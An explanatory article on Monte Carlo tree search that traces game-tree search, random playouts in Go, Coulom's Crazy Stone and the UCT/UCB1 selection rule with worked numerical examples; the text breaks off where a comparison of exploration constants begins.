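# Monte Carlo tree search and its role in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

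## Game trees, evaluation and random playouts before 2006

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for choosing a move in a game, or an action in a planning problem. A program runs many simulated continuations from the current position and grows a search tree in the directions where the results look promising. The method took shape in 2006 in programs for the board game Go, starting with Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone. About a decade later, DeepMind used it for search in AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players, and then in AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. MCTS combines two older techniques, the tree search of chess programs and the scoring of positions by random games, each of which had a serious weakness in Go.

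### Minimax and alpha-beta search

A position, or state, is a complete description of a game at one moment. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes a chess position by the placement of the pieces, the side to move, the right to castle, the last move played and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because the rules depend on all of them. A game tree starts from one position, the root, and branches for every legal move, then for every reply, and so on down to finished games. A program can hold only part of such a tree in memory, and the positions at the edge of that part are called its leaves.

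A policy is a way of playing: for each position it gives every legal move a probability. The value of a position under a policy is the average result when both players follow that policy from there on. Perfect play is the special case in which neither side ever makes a mistake, and in a game without chance or hidden information every position has a definite value under perfect play, usually written v\*. For a finished game v\* is just the result. For any other position s,

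v\*(s) = the maximum, over all legal moves, of −v\*(s′),

where s′ is the position after the move and each value belongs to the player whose turn it is. The minus sign is there because a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the player who allowed it. Working backward through the tree with this rule is minimax search.

In Shannon's example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and each of the nine resulting positions has a score, with higher scores favouring White. Black will answer each move with the reply that leads to the lowest score, so White compares only these minima, which are +1, −7 and −6. White therefore plays the first move, which guarantees at least +1.

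Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has examined every reply to the first move and found the move worth +1. The first reply it examines to the second move leads to −7. White already has a better move, so the two remaining replies cannot change the decision and the program skips them. If the first reply it examines to the third move is also worse than +1, it skips the other two and has scored five positions instead of nine. How many positions it skips depends on the order in which it examines them. If it had started with the −7 move, continued with the −6 move and left the +1 move until last, it would have skipped nothing.

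In a tree with w moves in every position and a depth of d, full minimax scores w^d leaves. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed that alpha-beta must score at least w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 of them, where ⌈d/2⌉ and ⌊d/2⌋ are d/2 rounded up and down. With 35 moves and a depth of eight, that is about 3 million leaves instead of 2.25 trillion. Real programs come close to this minimum. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) list four chess programs whose trees were between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum size as usually calculated, though they argue that the true minimum is smaller. Alpha-beta therefore lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same effort.

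Even a search that goes twice as deep falls far short of the end of the game. Silver, Huang and colleagues introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), where they estimated that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves. That gives roughly 10^123 move sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go, too many to search even with the exponents halved. So the program has to stop at some depth and score the positions there by other means.

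Shannon's evaluation function for chess scores a position by adding up material, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It then subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. Shannon specified that the formula works only in quiet positions, which matters a good deal for Go. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is nine points ahead but loses that lead on the next move. A chess program therefore follows captures until the position is quiet before applying the formula.

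### Why chess methods failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, normally 19×19. Stones do not move once placed. A player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. At the end, each side counts the territory it controls plus either its captures or its stones on the board, depending on the rules.

Chess methods failed at Go because they lacked a way to score the leaves of the search tree, not just because the game is so large. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), Coulom pointed out that 9×9 Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves to choose from, yet chess techniques had not produced a program that could beat experienced human players on the 9×9 board. Coulom also noted that most Go positions stay unsettled even when no capture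 is available, so a search has no quiet position at which to stop and score.

Go has no equivalent of material in chess, and counting territory is a poor guide to who is ahead. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 article by Sylvain Gelly and colleagues, explains that one player's lead in territory is often offset by the other's better strategic position, and that a stone played early can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. The best evaluation functions known at the time performed at a beginner's level. According to Müller's *Counting the Score*, many early Go programs picked moves with selective, goal-oriented move generators and never computed a score for the whole board.

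### Random playouts as an evaluation

A finished game needs no evaluation function, since the rules give the result. A program can therefore score an unfinished game crudely by playing it to the end many times with random moves and averaging the results. Each of these fast games is called a playout, or rollout.

*A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (Abramson and Korf, 1987) proposed defining a position's value as the expected outcome when both sides play at random. Abramson and Korf complained that textbooks described evaluation functions as estimates of a position's "worth" or "strength" without saying what that meant, and that nobody can check the obvious candidate, the value under perfect play, in a real game. Random play is unrealistic, but a program has no better information about what happens beyond the edge of its search, and a strong position ought to be easier to win even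 for a player who moves at random.

In tic-tac-toe experiments, choosing the move with the best expected outcome led to about a sixth as many errors as using a standard evaluation function. In Othello on reduced boards, it led to about a third as many. On the full Othello board, Abramson and Korf estimated the expected outcome from a sample of playouts, and their program beat a hand-made evaluation function 48–2. But neither side looked ahead, the hand-made function was far from the best available, and the sampling program took up to an hour per move while its opponent took at most two seconds. *Expected-outcome* (Abramson, 1990) later presented the model as a general evaluation method that needs only the rules of the game.

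The physicist Bernd Brügmann brought playouts to Go with Gobble, a program described in *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993). Its only Go knowledge beyond the rules was a ban on filling in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group safe from capture. Without the ban, random players destroy their own living groups and the game never ends. To get more information from each playout, Gobble credited the result to every point that a player had been the first to occupy, early or late in the game, a shortcut later known as "all moves as first". It also used simulated annealing, a technique from physics that makes the playouts gradually less random as results come in.

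On an empty 9×9 board, 10,000 playouts were enough for Gobble to rate the centre above the edges and corners, a sound rule of thumb that nobody had programmed in. Brügmann estimated the program's strength at about 25 kyu. (Amateur ranks count down from 30 kyu or more for beginners to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan.) This was stronger than a human novice but far weaker than the good programs of the day. Coulom later recalled that the field did not take the work seriously.

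A group in Paris took up Monte Carlo Go again after 2000. In 2003 Bouzy and Helmstetter, in *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, reduced the method to its basic elements in two programs, Olga and Oleg. The basic procedure, flat Monte Carlo, gives every legal move the same number of playouts and then plays the move with the best average, without using a tree.

The method's drawback is statistical error, which shrinks like 1/√N for an average over N playouts, so halving it takes four times as many. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the standard deviation of one playout is at most 0.5, and that of the average is at most 0.5/√N. For N = 10,000 this bound is 0.005, and the usual 95% margin is twice that, or 0.01. Coulom (2007), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, likewise gives about 10,000 playouts for a precision of 0.01. Each candidate move needs its own 10,000 playouts, so the 361 moves on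 an empty 19×19 board need 3.6 million. At the 5,000 playouts per second reported by Coulom (2009), in *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go*, the first move of the game would take twelve minutes.

Bouzy and Helmstetter tested their programs, Olga and Oleg, on 9×9 against each other and against two programs built on Go knowledge, Bouzy's own Indigo and the free program GNU Go. GNU Go beat both by more than 30 points a game. The results against Indigo were close, with Oleg winning by an average of 4.9 points and Olga losing by 1.8. Olga beat Oleg by 10.4. This was a respectable result for programs with almost no Go knowledge, but it did not carry over to 19×19, where Oleg lost seven games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points.

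Most later work reports strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. In its common form, a player rated D points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). Equal ratings therefore give 50%, and a gap of 230 points gives 79%, the conversion that Silver and colleagues used for AlphaGo. Because each player gets a single number, Elo cannot accurately represent circular results like those between Oleg, Indigo and Olga, and a rating earned against one set of opponents can be misleading about results against another.

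### Where flat playouts mislead

More computing time reduces the statistical error of flat Monte Carlo. It does nothing about a second error, which comes from the random opponent.

Suppose a program must choose between two moves, A and B. After move A, the opponent has 40 possible replies. The program wins 90% of the playouts after 39 of them and loses every playout after the fortieth. A random playout is equally likely to use each reply, so A averages 39/40 × 0.90 + 1/40 × 0 ≈ 0.88. Move B is sound and wins 60% of the playouts whatever the reply. Flat Monte Carlo therefore chooses A and loses the game when a competent opponent finds the fortieth reply. Minimax over the same replies would have scored A at 0 and B at 0.60.

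Extra playouts only make the program more likely to make this mistake. With 100 per move, the gap between 0.88 and 0.60 is almost five times its standard error, and with 10,000 it is nearly fifty times. The average converges on the value of A under random play, which is not the quantity of interest. Brügmann recognised this and wrote that his algorithm could at best play perfectly against a "dumb opponent". Gobble made pointless threats to capture stones because a random player sometimes fails to respond to them. Oleg's results are consistent with this limit. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 playouts gained it 12.7 points a game, but going to 100,000 gained only 3.2 more, barely outside the margin of error.

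Random playouts can also undervalue a winning position. In Coulom's example, one move wins immediately and all the others lose immediately. Any decent player would win, but with 40 moves available, random playouts would score the position at 0.025.

An obvious remedy is to keep separate averages for the opponent's replies and apply minimax to them. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried this to a depth of two, and both programs were slightly weaker, by 2.1 and 2.4 points. (For Olga the comparison is not clean, because the deeper version also used the all-moves-as-first shortcut to save time.) One reason is that the number of averages grows with the square of the number of moves, and another is that minimax handles noise badly. If eleven moves have equal value and each estimate is off by a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate will on average be 1.58 too high, because the maximum selects the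 move with the luckiest estimate. Taking the minimum over replies errs downward in the same way, and the two errors do not cancel exactly. Bouzy and Helmstetter calculated that the maximum becomes reliable only when the best move leads the rest by about four times the error.

Alpha-beta search with playouts at the leaves also requires a lot of computation. In *Virtual Global Search*, Cazenave estimated that it needs at least g × 2w^(d/2) playouts, where g is the number of playouts per leaf, w the number of candidate moves and d the search depth. Searching three moves deep with 100 playouts per leaf, his program took 15.8 seconds to choose its first move on a 9×9 board with eight candidates, and 118 seconds with sixteen. Restricting the search to eight candidates also brings back the risk of leaving out an important reply.

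Bouzy's progressive pruning saves playouts by using statistics to drop bad moves early. Each move first gets 100 playouts. The program then keeps an interval around each move's average, with a width set by the remaining error, and drops a move once its whole interval lies below that of another move. It stops when only one move is left, when the remaining moves are too close to tell apart, or when it reaches a fixed limit. With the narrowest intervals that Bouzy and Helmstetter tested, Olga played a game in 10 minutes, compared with 150 minutes for intervals eight times as wide, but it was about nine points weaker.

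In their tests, a pruned move was never reconsidered. This is tolerable for flat playouts, because every playout of a move samples the same distribution and early estimates seldom change much. Coulom called permanent pruning inside a growing tree "very dangerous". As the search learns which replies and follow-ups are good, it plays them more often, so a move's results drift away from their early average. A move that depends on one strong follow-up looks poor while the follow-ups are random, and progressive pruning may discard it before the search finds that follow-up. Coulom built Crazy Stone to give bad moves fewer and fewer playouts without ever reducing their chance of another to zero.

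## Crazy Stone and the four-step loop, 2006

Earlier programs that combined a tree with playouts first searched to produce the leaves, then scored them with batches of playouts. In Crazy Stone, every random game starts at the root, runs through the tree built so far, may add one position to it, and changes how likely each move is to be chosen in later games. Coulom presented the method at a conference in Turin in May 2006. Two variants appeared the same year: UCT, by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, and Objective Monte-Carlo, by Guillaume Chaslot and colleagues. All three fit a four-step loop. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2008), Chaslot, Bakkes and colleagues called the steps selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation.

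### The standard loop

The tree at first holds only the root. The program then runs the following loop.

```
until time runs out:
    node = root
    do:                                      # 1. select
        node = position after select_move(node)
    while node is in the tree and the game is not over
    if node is not in the tree:              # 2. expand
        add node with N = 0 and W = 0
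    r = playout(node)                        # 3. simulate
    while node exists:                       # 4. backpropagate
        N(node) = N(node) + 1
        W(node) = W(node) + r
        r = -r
        node = parent(node)
play the root move with the largest N
```

One pass through all four steps is called a simulation, though many papers use that word for the third step alone, the playout. Each node stores a visit count N, which is the number of simulations that have passed through it, and the total W of their results. The average result, or action value, is Q = W/N.

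A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for the player who made the move leading to the node. The player choosing between moves therefore wants the one with the highest Q. Because the players alternate and one player's win is the other's loss, the result changes sign at each step on the way back to the root.

The selection rule should mostly follow moves that have done well, since a competent player would choose them, but it should sometimes return to the others, because a bad average over a few playouts may be bad luck. The first aim is called exploitation and the second exploration. UCT, for instance, balances them by adding to each move's average a bonus that shrinks as the move gets more visits.

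Adding one position per simulation keeps the tree small, with at most n + 1 nodes after n simulations. Chaslot's thesis, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), describes alternatives, such as storing all of a node's children at once after a set number of visits, and finds that the choice generally has little effect on playing strength. According to the thesis, the method can be used when the results have fixed bounds, the program has the full rules, and games end reasonably soon.

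### One simulation in detail

Suppose Black is to move at the root and has three moves, A, B and C. White can answer A with D or E, and if White plays D, Black can continue with G or H. Seven simulations have already added seven nodes below the root, but H is not yet in the tree.

In the eighth simulation, the selection rule first picks A, which has the best average for Black. White moves next, and the rule picks D, which has a better average for White than E. Black can then play G, which the search has already tried, or H, which it has not. The rule picks H, and the program adds it to the tree. The program then plays a random game from H, and White wins.

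| Node | Player who moved | N before | W before | Q before | N after | W after | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | White | 7 | −1 | −0.14 | 8 | 0 | 0.00 |
| A | Black | 4 | +2 | +0.50 | 5 | +1 | +0.20 |
| B | Black | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| C | Black | 1 | −1 | −1.00 | 1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| D, reply to A | White | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 3 | +1 | +0.33 |
| E, reply to A | White | 1 | −1 | −1.00 | 1 | −1 | −1.00 |
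| F, reply to B | White | 1 | −1 | −1.00 | 1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| G, after A and D | Black | 1 | +1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1 | +1.00 |
| H, after A and D | Black | – | – | – | 1 | −1 | −1.00 |

Black lost the playout, so H and A each receive −1, while D and the root receive +1. The five nodes off the path keep their numbers. White's reply D now looks better and A looks worse, so later simulations are somewhat less likely to reach A, and somewhat more likely to follow D when they do.

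### Uneven growth and stopping at any time

This shift toward good replies corrects the main error of flat playouts. In the earlier example, flat Monte Carlo chose a losing move because only one of the opponent's 40 replies refuted it. A tree search simulates that reply more often as the opponent keeps winning with it. The other replies average 0.90, so once the refutation receives more than a third of the simulations through the losing move, that move's average drops below two thirds of 0.90, or 0.60. The sound move averages 0.60, so the program switches to it.

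It also makes the tree lopsided. An empty 9×9 board offers 81 first moves and 80 replies to each. With 10,000 simulations, a tree that grew evenly would cover the first two moves completely, using 6,561 nodes, and the remaining simulations would cover less than 1% of the third level. If instead half of the simulations at each node follow the same move, the main line reaches a depth of about 13 moves, since 10,000 can be halved 13 times before it falls to about 1. However, the search then explores the other moves only briefly.

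Every simulation updates the numbers at the root immediately, so the program can stop after any of them and have a move ready. Coulom considered this convenient for managing time in a game. Bouzy's 2004 method deepened its tree one level at a time, kept only the best-looking moves after each round, and produced no new result until a round was complete. Alpha-beta programs also often search one level deeper at a time so that they can stop early, but as Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, each improvement requires a whole extra level.

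### Choosing the move and keeping the tree

When time runs out, most programs play the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average. An average from three visits is unreliable, even if all three were wins, whereas a move with 6,000 visits has kept its good results through repeated searches for a strong reply. Chaslot's thesis compared ways of choosing the final move in the Go program Mango. It found no significant difference between them with enough simulations, but playing the highest average was significantly weaker with less than a second per move.

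The two criteria can disagree if the search finds a refutation of the most-visited move shortly before the deadline, because the move's average falls while it still leads in visits. When they disagreed, the Go program Erica kept searching until one move led on both counts. According to Browne and colleagues, this raised its winning rate against GNU Go from 47% to 55%.

After the program moves and the opponent replies, the new position is usually already in the tree, two levels below the old root. The program makes it the new root, keeps everything beneath it and deletes the rest. In the small example, if Black plays A and White answers D, the next search starts with D's three visits and the nodes G and H. The old numbers remain valid because each node's results concern only the play that follows it. If half of 10,000 simulations went through the chosen move and half of those went through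 the reply, the next search starts with 2,500 simulations. If the opponent plays a move the search rarely tried, it starts with very few.

### How Crazy Stone chose its moves

Coulom's 2006 algorithm differs from the standard loop at every step. He compared its structure to an algorithm from operations research, which Chang, Fu and Marcus (2002) presented in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm is for problems in which an action brings a reward and leads, partly by chance, to a new state. It estimates the value of a state by sampling the actions available there, using the results so far to decide which action to sample next. They proved that the bias of the estimate is at most of order (H ln N)/N, where N is the number of samples per state in each stage and H is the number of steps to look ahead.

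*Markov Decision Processes, AlphaGo, and Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a 2017 tutorial, traces the search in AlphaGo back to this algorithm. The algorithm's running time, however, can grow as (|A|N)^H, where |A| is the number of actions, N the number of samples and H the number of steps. With 10 actions, 100 samples and four steps, that is 10^12. Crazy Stone follows a single path per game and can stop after any game, so the amount of work doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

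Crazy Stone stores a new position only when a game passes through a node that an earlier game visited. For each node, it keeps the number of games, the sum of their scores and the sum of the squared scores. A score is the margin in points, not just a win or a loss, and the squares let the program calculate how widely the scores vary.

The program chooses moves at a node as it does in playouts until the node has been visited as many times as the board has points (81 on a 9×9 board). Coulom found this threshold by experiment. Playout moves are chosen at random, but with unequal weights. An ordinary move has a weight of 1. Rescuing a group of S stones from immediate capture adds 1,000 × S to a move's weight, and capturing such a group adds at least 10,000 × S. If a move that captures two stones competes with 60 ordinary moves, the program therefore chooses the capture with a probability of more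 than 99%. Coulom described these weights as arbitrary and did not try others. The program ran about 17,000 playouts per second from an empty board.

Past the threshold, Crazy Stone selects each move with a probability that depends on how likely it is to be better than the current best move. Let the moves be numbered 0 to M from best to worst, and let move i have an estimated value μᵢ with variance σᵢ². The program chooses move i with a probability proportional to

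uᵢ = exp(−2.4 (μ₀ − μᵢ) / √(2(σ₀² + σᵢ²))) + εᵢ.

Suppose two moves have estimated values of 5 and 2 points, each with a standard deviation of 2. Leaving out the small term ε, their weights are 1 and exp(−1.8) ≈ 0.17, so the second move gets about 14% of the simulations. If the estimates follow normal distributions, the probability that the second move is actually better is also about 14%. Once both standard deviations have fallen to 1, the second move's share of the simulations drops below 3%.

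The term εᵢ = (0.1 + 2^−i + aᵢ)/M gives every move some chance of being simulated. The value of aᵢ is 1 if the move is an atari, a threat to capture on the next turn, and 0 otherwise. If one of 61 moves is far ahead of the rest, a hopeless-looking move still gets about one simulation in 700, and an atari gets about one in 60. Coulom arrived at the constants in the formula by studying the program's tactical mistakes. An atari often forces a reply, and the search may underrate the atari until it finds the follow-up.

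Coulom had considered borrowing a rule from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which deals with dividing plays among slot machines whose payouts are unknown, but he had two objections. Bandit theory assumes that each machine's payouts follow a fixed distribution, whereas the results of a move change as the tree below it grows. Its rules are also designed to limit bad choices during play, but in a search a bad simulation does no harm if the final move is good.

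Coulom thought that methods for picking the best of several uncertain options suited the root better than the nodes below it. One such method would divide the simulations equally between two moves of equal variance, even if their values were far apart. Inside a tree, the better move should get more simulations because the value of the position depends mostly on that move. Kocsis and Szepesvári still used a bandit rule, which became the standard.

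### Averages, maxima and a mixture

Every node also needs a value to pass upward. The standard loop uses the average of all the games through the node, which is too low for the player to move because it includes games spent on inferior moves. Using the value of the best move instead gives an estimate that is too high when few games have been played, as happened when Bouzy and Helmstetter applied minimax to playout averages.

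Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions from games that Crazy Stone had played against itself, searching each position with 2^19 (524,288) simulations. He compared the value each method produced after a given number of simulations with a reference value from a search twice as long. The table gives the root mean square error in points, followed in brackets by the average error, which is negative when the method undervalued the position.

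| Simulations | Mean | Maximum | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.44 (−3.32) | 41.70 (+37.00) | 5.29 (−1.43) |
| 1,024 | 6.26 (−4.86) | 9.48 (+7.91) | 3.06 (+0.13) |
| 8,192 | 2.23 (−0.62) | 2.78 (+1.47) | 1.85 (+0.32) |
| 65,536 | 2.03 (−0.50) | 1.83 (+0.23) | 1.70 (+0.01) |
| 262,144 | 1.85 (−0.58) | 1.49 (+0.25) | 1.39 (−0.02) |

The maximum becomes more accurate than the mean only somewhere between 32,768 and 65,536 simulations. Most positions in the tree get only a handful of visits, so using the maximum throughout would be a poor choice.

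Mix, the formula that Crazy Stone used, combines the mean with the value of the move that has the most simulations. If that move has value v and n simulations, the node's value is

(w × mean + n × v) / (w + n).

On a 9×9 board the weight w is 162 until the node has 1,296 simulations, and one eighth of the node's simulations after that. In a node with 200 simulations, 20 of them on the leading move, that move counts for 11% of the value. With 1,000 simulations and 600 on the leading move, it counts for 79%. (Coulom added special cases for when the mean is higher than the value of the leading move.)

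The comparison favours Mix somewhat, because the reference values came from Mix. Coulom had less success with the variance of these values. His formula treats the uncertainty as if it stopped shrinking after 500 simulations, which he called "extremely primitive and inaccurate". He still regarded the backup method as his main improvement on earlier algorithms, but it was the first part that others dropped. Chaslot reports in his thesis that a later version of Crazy Stone returned to plain averages and got better results, as did almost every other program from 2007 on.

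### Matches and tournaments

Coulom tested Crazy Stone in 100-game matches on a 9×9 board. It won 61% of its games against the 2005 version of Indigo, which now combined playouts with a search three moves deep and seven moves wide. Crazy Stone used 5 minutes a game and Indigo used 8. Against GNU Go 3.6, Crazy Stone won 25% of its games with 4 minutes a game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16.

Coulom reported margins of error of 4.3 to 4.9 percentage points as 95% confidence intervals, but for 100 games these are one standard error, so the true 95% margins are about twice as wide. On the wider margins, the win over Indigo is only just significant, with an interval from about 51% to 71%, and the rise from 25% to 36% against GNU Go could be chance. The Indigo match is also an imperfect test of the search, because the two programs used different playouts and Indigo used Go knowledge to select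 its candidate moves.

Coulom's record of the 16-minute match, *Crazy Stone:0003-11 - GNU Go:3.6* (2006), shows that Crazy Stone used an average of 880 seconds of processor time per game and GNU Go used 22. Despite the extra computation, Crazy Stone was the weaker player, but it lost by an average of 4.2 points, whereas Olga and Oleg had lost to GNU Go by more than 30 in 2003. Hardware and thinking times differed, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to the tree.

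Most of Crazy Stone's losses came from tactics too deep for it, such as ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board with a long series of forced moves. GNU Go handled these easily. Crazy Stone won games by judging the whole board better. This fits the method, because random playouts give a fair idea of who is ahead overall but almost never complete the exact sequence of moves that a ladder may depend on.

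Crazy Stone did better in tournaments than its match against GNU Go would suggest. It won the formal division of the tenth computer Go tournament on KGS, an online Go server, ahead of eight other programs including GNU Go. Coulom attributed the win largely to luck because the tournament had only six rounds. Crazy Stone then took the gold medal in 9×9 Go at the 11th Computer Olympiad in Turin. In July, it went undefeated over eight rounds at the *Sixteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2006), though two of its three wins against AyaBot were by half a point. MoGo, a newcomer, lost its first game at that tournament.

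All of these results were on 9×9 boards. For 19×19, Coulom wrote that a global tree search "does not seem reasonable", and suggested searching over tactical goals, such as capturing a group, instead of single moves. A 19×19 game starts with 361 possible moves instead of 81 and lasts several times longer, and Crazy Stone's selection rule would take effect only after 361 visits to a node. But according to Chaslot's thesis, MCTS programs won every 19×19 tournament at the Computer Olympiads from 2007 on.

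## UCT: choosing moves by upper confidence bounds, 2006

The standard loop does not specify how the program chooses a move at each node. In *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) took their rule from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which Coulom had considered and rejected for Crazy Stone. The rule, UCB1, adds an uncertainty bonus to each move's average. The sum is an upper confidence bound, a value that the move's true average is unlikely to exceed. UCT is short for "UCB applied to trees".

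### Bandits and regret

A gambler chooses among several slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each machine pays out at random around a fixed average that the gambler does not know, and each play gives information about only that machine. Choosing which machine to play involves the same trade-off between exploitation and exploration as tree search.

Pure exploitation can fail badly. Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.9 and another pays 1 with probability 0.6. A gambler tries each once, then always plays the one with the higher average. There is a 6% chance (0.1 × 0.6) that the better machine pays nothing on its first play and the worse one pays 1. The gambler then never returns to the better machine, because its average stays at 0 and the other's stays above 0.

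Regret measures the loss from such choices. It is the expected difference between always playing the best machine and playing as the gambler actually did. If machine j has an average payout Δⱼ below the best, and the gambler plays it Tⱼ(n) times in n plays, then, as Lange (2014), in *Bandit-Based Methods*, derives from the definition,

regret after n plays = the sum over all machines of Δⱼ × E[Tⱼ(n)],

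where E stands for the expected value. It is therefore enough to limit how often the gambler plays each inferior machine. Alternating between the two machines above for 10,000 plays costs 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500. A gambler who picks a machine at random one time in ten, and otherwise plays the one with the better average, does much better but still wastes about 5% of all plays, however long the game lasts.

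In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that, under mild assumptions, the number of plays of an inferior machine must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the total number of plays. For payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their formula gives about 30 plays of the worse machine in 10,000. They also found strategies that reach this limit in the long run, but these strategies need the entire history of payouts and are generally hard to compute. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer gave a much simpler rule, UCB1, which keeps regret logarithmic after any number of plays and for any payouts between 0 and 1.

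### The UCB1 bonus

UCB1 first plays every machine once. After that, if there have been t plays in total and s of them were on a given machine, that machine's score is

average payout + √(2 ln t / s),

and UCB1 plays the machine with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as a machine gets more plays. It grows slowly while the gambler plays other machines, so UCB1 never abandons a machine for good.

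The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For s independent payouts between 0 and 1 with true average μ, the probability that the observed average is at least a below μ is at most e^(−2sa²). The same limit applies to an average that is too high by a. Auer and colleagues wanted this probability to be at most t^(−4), which means setting 2sa² = 4 ln t. Solving for a gives

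a = √(2 ln t / s).

After 100 plays, the probability that a machine's true average exceeds its score is at most one in 100 million for any given s.

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* describes the idea behind the rule as optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the machine with the highest score really is good, playing it is right. Otherwise, its score is high because the gambler knows little about it, and playing it reduces that uncertainty and lowers its bonus.

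### How often UCB1 picks a worse machine

UCB1 plays a worse machine i instead of the best one only if machine i has at least as high a score. That requires at least one of three things:

- The best machine's average is too low by at least its bonus.
- Machine i's average is too high by at least its bonus.
- Twice machine i's bonus is more than the gap Δ between the two true averages.

If none of them holds, the best machine's score is above its true average, which is at least machine i's true average plus twice machine i's bonus, and that sum is above machine i's score.

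The third condition stops holding once machine i has had 8 ln n/Δ² plays, because 2√(2 ln n / s) is then no larger than Δ. The first two are rare errors, each with a probability of at most t^(−4). The proof has to allow for every combination of play counts for the two machines, and there are at most t² of these at time t. The errors therefore contribute at most 2t² × t^(−4) = 2/t² at each step, and adding this up over all t gives π²/3, or about 3.3. This is why the exponent is as large as 4. Rounding the first number up to a whole play adds at most 1, so the expected number of plays of machine i is at most

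8 ln n/Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

With a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 plays, this is 818.7 + 1 + 3.3, or about 823. With a million plays it is only about 1,232, while the gambler who plays at random one time in ten would choose the worse machine about 50,000 times.

The bound is loose. If both averages exactly equaled their true values, the two scores would be level after the worse machine had received about 156 of the 10,000 plays. For gaps below about 0.086, the bound exceeds the 10,000 plays available, so it is uninformative.

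Auer and colleagues also ran tests with two and ten machines, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 plays. Their variant UCB1-Tuned did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of them, although they could not prove a bound for it. Its bonus is √((ln t / s) × V), where V is an upper estimate of the variance of the machine's payouts, capped at 1/4. The bonus is therefore at most 0.5·√(ln t / s), about a third of UCB1's. A rule that explores at random with a probability that shrinks in proportion to 1/t usually did best, but only after they tuned it for each set of machines.

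### One bandit at every node

UCT treats every node of the search tree as a separate bandit problem. The legal moves are the machines, and the result of a simulation is the payout. In the standard loop, the selection step becomes:

```
select_move(node):
    if node has an untried move:
        return an untried move
    return the move m with the largest
        Q(m) + c * sqrt(ln N(node) / N(m))
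```

Here N(node) is the number of visits to the current position, N(m) is the number of visits to the move, Q(m) is the move's average result for the player whose turn it is, and c is a constant. Setting c = √2 gives UCB1. A program that records every result from Black's point of view makes the same choice at White's nodes by subtracting the bonus and picking the move with the lowest score.

The rest of the loop does not change. Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, notes that the backup is an ordinary running average and would work with other ways of choosing moves. Wu also treats the tree and the playouts as one policy, which the search has updated only in the positions it has visited. On this view, MCTS is a standard reinforcement learning method concentrated on the current position.

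Kocsis and Szepesvári were addressing a wider class of problems than board games, including those in which an action's outcome depends partly on chance. A 1999 algorithm by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng could already find a nearly optimal action in such problems by sampling a tree of fixed width and depth, but the tree could be enormous. With two actions, an allowed error of 0.1 and future rewards discounted by 10% per step, the formulas give a width of about 200 and a depth of about 46, even with all constants set to 1, which means more than 10^105 leaves. Ignoring half of the actions at every step would reduce the work by a factor of 2^D for a depth of D, or about a million for D = 20. Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted a search that identifies which actions to ignore as it goes, gives a reasonable answer if stopped early and finds the best action if it runs long enough.

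Their original algorithm differs slightly from the loop above. It ends a simulation early with a probability of one over the number of visits to the current state, and scores that state with an evaluation function. The simulation therefore always ends on a state's first visit, and has a one in ten chance of ending on its tenth. At the end, the program plays the action with the highest average rather than the one with the most visits.

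Coulom's objection that a wasted simulation does no harm applies mainly at the root, where only the final choice matters. Below the root, they distort the average that each node passes up the tree. For payouts with fixed averages, a node's expected average falls short of the best move's value by exactly the regret divided by the number of visits. In the example with a gap of 0.3, the shortfall after 10,000 visits is at most 0.3 × 823/10,000, or about 0.025. A rule with low regret therefore makes plain averages usable as estimates of a position's value under good play.

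Coulom also objected that payouts inside a tree drift as the search below finds better moves. This drift does break the UCB1 proof. Auer and colleagues could relax the assumption that payouts are independent, but their proof still required each machine's next expected payout to stay the same whatever had happened before. Kocsis and Szepesvári responded by leaving the value of the constant c open and arguing that a large enough value would make the bonus cover the drift too.

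Coulom later adopted the bandit rule. In a November 2007 talk on Crazy Stone, he presented a search that used UCB, with an adjustable constant, at every position visited more than a set number of times.

### How the constant changes the choice

In this example, a program has run 100 simulations from a position with three moves, so both formulas use ln 100, which is about 4.605. The table compares UCB1's bonus with UCB1-Tuned's maximum bonus, which is smaller.

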